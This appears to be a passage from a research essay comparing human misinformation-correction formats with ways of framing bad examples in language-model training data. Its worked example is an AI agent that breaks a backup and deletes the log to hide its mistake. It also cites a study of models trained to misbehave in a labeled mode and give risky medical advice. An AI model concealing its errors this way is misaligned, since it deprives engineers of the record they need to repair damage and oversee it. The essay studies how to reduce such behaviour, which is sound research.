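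A warning requires a similar reversal. On the sqlite3 page, the warning comes before the insecure code, but a user asks for code without giving a warning. A model with the page in its prompt could probably infer that it should write different code, but training on the page may not teach it to do so. In the celebrity experiment, the researchers closed this gap by having a model write out what the documents implied and adding those inferences to the training data. For a warning, the added data could be ordinary requests for database queries, paired with safe answers.

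People can also remember reading a correction. Training changes a model's weights but doesn't give it a separate record of each document to consult. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that this makes trained models less flexible than people and animals. When they built a system that put the relevant training document back into the prompt, the model used the information in it much more flexibly. Their system always found the right document, which a real search tool would not always do.

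People forget these occasions too, so human results from delayed tests are probably a better guide to training than results from immediate tests.

### When the correction is in the prompt

Several recent studies put a correction or a negation directly in a model's prompt and test how well the model uses it. This is probably easier than learning from a correction during training. The model's weights don't change in these tests, so the results can't show what training on a correction would do.

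A statement can still influence a model after it has been corrected. In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) gave nine models short texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and had them complete a sentence confirming the day. In eight of the models, the odds of Thursday over Monday were about two to ten times higher than when the first sentence said that a dinner, not the meeting, was on Thursday. The models may still have favored Monday. In six of the nine, the old day affected the answer through the text that followed it, including the correction. Ding concludes that adding a correction is a weaker remedy than removing the original text.

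People in the warehouse fire experiments kept a conclusion that had lost its support, but models can also make the opposite mistake, and often drop a conclusion that still has some. In one task from *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026), a model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. The researchers then withdrew the winner's priority. Ten open models had all chosen correctly at first. When the withdrawal changed the right answer, they were correct 93.1% of the time, but when the original winner also had the highest score and so should still have won, they were correct only 46.7% of the time. Having the models reason briefly in writing raised the second figure to 74.5%. Across four sets of tasks, telling models to review the remaining evidence helped by only about three points.

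Models also have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. These are strange questions, though, and a model might reasonably interpret the "not" as a mistake.

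*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses more natural sentences. Six open models completed sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" correctly 45% to 58% of the time, compared with 92% to 97% without the "not." Adding "not" almost always moved the probabilities in the right direction, but often not far enough. Later parts of the network favored words that commonly appear with "amphibian," such as "frog," which Zhou and colleagues trace to pretraining. When the models did handle negation, they mostly formed a positive representation of what was left, such as a liquid or a solid for "not gas," much as people remember "not guilty" as "innocent."

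Naming something to forbid it can also backfire. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports that telling a model not to use a word sometimes makes the word more likely, and suggests writing instructions that don't mention the word. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) found that a forbidden idea came back more strongly when a longer text followed the instruction, but that repeating text after the instruction helped suppress the idea.

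Unexplained corrections from other people or models are weak too. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), four models answered questions, saw answers from six simulated peers, and answered again. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, models abandoned a correct answer 62.9% of the time, compared with 15.6% when the peers disagreed among themselves. When all six were right, models fixed a wrong answer 51.5% of the time, compared with 32.7% when the peers disagreed. Qu and colleagues suggest that correct peers had less effect than wrong ones because they gave no reasons, and compare this with human research on corrections without explanations. But the questions that models first got wrong were probably harder, which could also explain the difference.

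A model that can recognize an error may not act on it. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, collected wrong answers that three models could identify as wrong when asked separate questions. When the models continued writing after one of these answers, they retracted it in 1.5% to 26% of cases. Finetuning them to retract wrong answers raised the rate. If a model can fail to use its ability to recognize errors within a single response, a warning that taught it to recognize bad code might not keep it from writing that code.

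### Comparing the formats

Most of the human formats have some counterpart in training experiments. For replacement facts, the nearest result comes from Tian and Rizoiu, who trained a model on false capitals and then on the true ones. Afterward it preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. But in their card game, which uses a model's answers to choose a capital, it was right only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A model that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same extra training.

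That result comes from three runs of one model. When the researchers added the false statements alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, accuracy in the game after correction was 82.7%. This setup is closer to that of a developer whose warning-framed documents are mixed with a large amount of accurate text, so the milder result is probably more relevant.

A replacement also has to correct the right part of a claim. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police reported legal action against 183 people, including 24 charged over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on versions of the posts that changed the number and the wording separately. Models trained on the correct number with the words "arrests for arson" still described arson arrests in 58.3% of their answers, while models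 trained on the inflated number with accurate wording never did.

Prebunking has a counterpart in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), which prepared a model for bad training data before the model saw any. The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter base model from Nvidia on documents about AIs that misbehave only in a specially labeled mode. In one document, a user reports jaw pain and a heavy left arm, and the AI recommends rest and ibuprofen. A researcher's note then explains that these symptoms could signal a heart emergency and that the AI would normally tell the user to get urgent care.

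Next, they finetuned the model on risky advice that carried the same label. When they tested it without the label, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model finetuned with the label but not trained on the documents. The benefit didn't carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model from the same family, and ordinary inoculation prompts reduced risky advice further. The documents are warning-framed data, but the experiment measured how they changed the effect of later training. It didn't isolate what the model learned from the bad advice in them.

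In the table, "close" and "loose" describe how similar the human and training experiments are, whether or not their results agree. "Untested" means that none of the training experiments covered so far isolates the format.

| Format | Finding in people | Nearest training result | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare label | Lowers belief, but much of the benefit is gone in a week | Slocum and colleagues: calling a document fake reduced belief only in egregious claims | Close |
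| Warning before | A specific warning halved use of a retracted claim in the same session | Slocum and colleagues: a longer disclaimer that identified the false parts did little for plausible claims | Loose, because people also read a retraction later |
| Warning after | Labels shown after headlines worked better a week later than labels shown before | None | Untested |
| Replacement fact | People mostly stop using a retracted cause when they have another | Tian and Rizoiu: later training on the truth restored direct answers, but not always decisions | Loose, because the truth came in separate training |
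| Refutation with reasons | Works better than a bare retraction, but usually includes a replacement fact | Kutasov and colleagues: more ethical reasoning cut misbehavior from 15% to about 3% | Loose, because the AI behaved well in both sets of examples |
| Positive opposite | People remember a description better when it has no "not" to lose | Tice and colleagues: documents about AIs acting well cut harmful choices from 45% to 9% | Loose, because the documents also gave reasons |
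| Source discrediting | Suspicion about a source reduces reliance on its claims | Berglund and colleagues: models learned to favor the more reliable of two sources | Loose, because no text called a source unreliable |
| Prebunking | Learning a misleading technique makes people harder to fool with it | O'Brien and colleagues: explaining a labeled mode beforehand reduced the harm from later bad advice | Loose, because the later data also carried the label |

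Only the bare label has a close match, and it is also among the weaker formats in people. Results for source discrediting are mixed even within training, since the sources cited in Slocum and colleagues' documents made no difference. Their blog post about the technique didn't protect models either, so a model may need more than a general explanation of what is coming.

### Four versions of a story about deleted logs

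Suppose a developer wants to include a story in the training data about an AI agent that breaks a backup and deletes the log of what it did. The developer could write this story in several ways.

| Format | Text |
|---|---|
| Label first | Never do this. The agent had broken a backup. It deleted the log to hide its mistake. |
| Refutation with reasons | The agent had broken a backup. It deleted the log to hide its mistake. That was wrong, because the engineers needed the log to repair the damage. |
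| Positive opposite | The agent had broken a backup. It kept the log and reported its mistake, because the engineers needed the log to repair the damage. |
| Refutation with masking | The agent had broken a backup. It [deleted the log to hide its mistake]. That was wrong, because the engineers needed the log to repair the damage. |

For simplicity, treat each word as one token. The most important prediction comes right after "It," where the story could go either way.

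When the label comes first, the correct prediction there is "deleted," followed by "the," "log," "to" and "hide," all with "Never do this" in the context. As with the sqlite3 page, how much of this training carries over to text without a warning depends on the model.

In the refutation, the correct prediction is also "deleted," but nothing before it signals that deleting the log is wrong. Training therefore directly raises the chance of a deletion after an agent breaks a backup, which is when a real agent might have reason to delete the log. The model learns to predict "That was wrong" only after the deletion. The refutation's reasons could still improve the model's behavior through out-of-context reasoning, but they would have to outweigh the direct training on "deleted."

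With the positive opposite, the correct prediction is "kept." The probabilities of all possible next words add up to one, so making "kept" more likely leaves less probability for the others. If "kept" rises from 20% to 60% and the other probabilities shrink in proportion, "deleted" falls from 10% to 5%, though in a real model they might not shrink evenly. The writer could still mention the bad option by adding "instead of deleting it" after "kept the log," because the model would then learn to predict "deleting" only after the agent had made the right choice.

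The last version uses loss masking, which leaves chosen words in the document but removes them from the loss:

loss = −Σ mᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the word at position i, and mᵢ is 0 if that word is masked and 1 otherwise. The model isn't trained to predict the seven words in brackets, but it still uses them to predict "That was wrong." This trains it to judge a deletion without training it to write one. However, masking leaves the model with no example of what to do after "It," so it would make sense to combine masking with stories about agents that keep the log.

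Masking worked fairly well in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on facts about invented authors and masked the authors' names. The model then used a name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary training. But it also answered fewer questions fully correctly, 20.8% instead of 28.2%. In another experiment, they masked the toxic parts of Reddit comments. That model recognized toxic text better, and wrote less of it, than a model trained on the same comments without masking. Its writing still became somewhat more toxic as they added more toxic comments.

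Names and insults are easy to mark for masking, but misconduct can extend over many steps. *RSI-Prime* (2026), which trains AI agents on records of earlier work, masks a whole message if it contributed to any bad decision. This can also remove good work from the loss. Masking offers no guarantee, because the masked words remain in the model's input. *Surprise Masking* (2026) notes that its reductions in risk for private data are measured results, not a formal privacy guarantee. An unmasked sentence such as "AI agents often do this" could also teach the wrong lesson.

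Masking has no equivalent among human correction formats, since people can't choose to learn from only half of a sentence. The human findings on the order of a correction could also mislead a developer. People did somewhat better when the correction came last, but in training that order puts the bad behavior before any warning.

### Similar results with different causes

The strongest objection to using human research here is based on such differences. People and models can produce the same result for unrelated reasons, and Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call overlooking this the "ascription fallacy." Studying how an airplane flies, for example, doesn't explain how a bird does.

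Their main example is Centaur, a language model finetuned on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers present it as a step toward a unified theory of the mind. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that it was trained to match those choices, so its success is weak evidence of how people make them. On one standard decision task, other language models exposed only to descriptions of the task's structure matched people's behavior about as well.

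The same objection applies to corrections. People may keep blaming the paint in the warehouse because they have no other explanation for the explosions, whereas a model may repeat a false claim because training made the claim's wording more likely. Giving another cause could therefore help people by filling the gap in the story, without making the model any less likely to repeat the claim.

Repetition can also affect models' judgments differently from people's. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) showed four models a simulated social media feed in which one statement appeared five times, then asked them to rate that statement and some new ones. Google's Gemma model rated repeated statements as truer, as people do. A Qwen model rated them higher for truth but also for other qualities, such as interest, while a Llama model rated them only slightly truer.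 Repetition had no effect on truth ratings from OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. The study tested repetition only within a prompt, but if an effect this reliable in people varies so much between models, the effects of correction formats in training could vary too.

A developer can still test a format without knowing why it works in people. They could train a copy of the model on each version of the log story and count how often each copy deletes logs. Human research would only suggest which formats to try. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) replies to critics who doubt that language models can reveal how people process language. It accepts a comparison between studying these models and studying alien minds. Researchers could learn a lot about an alien by experiment without assuming that it thinks like a person.

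This reply weakens the role of the human findings, because if the causes differ, a format that fails in people could still work in training. Human evidence alone therefore can't rule a format out. The case for a format is stronger when the training calculation supports it independently, as it does for the positive opposite, which gives people no "not" to forget and trains a model directly on the words for the good action. A refutation that starts with the misdeed lacks that support, even if it works well on readers.
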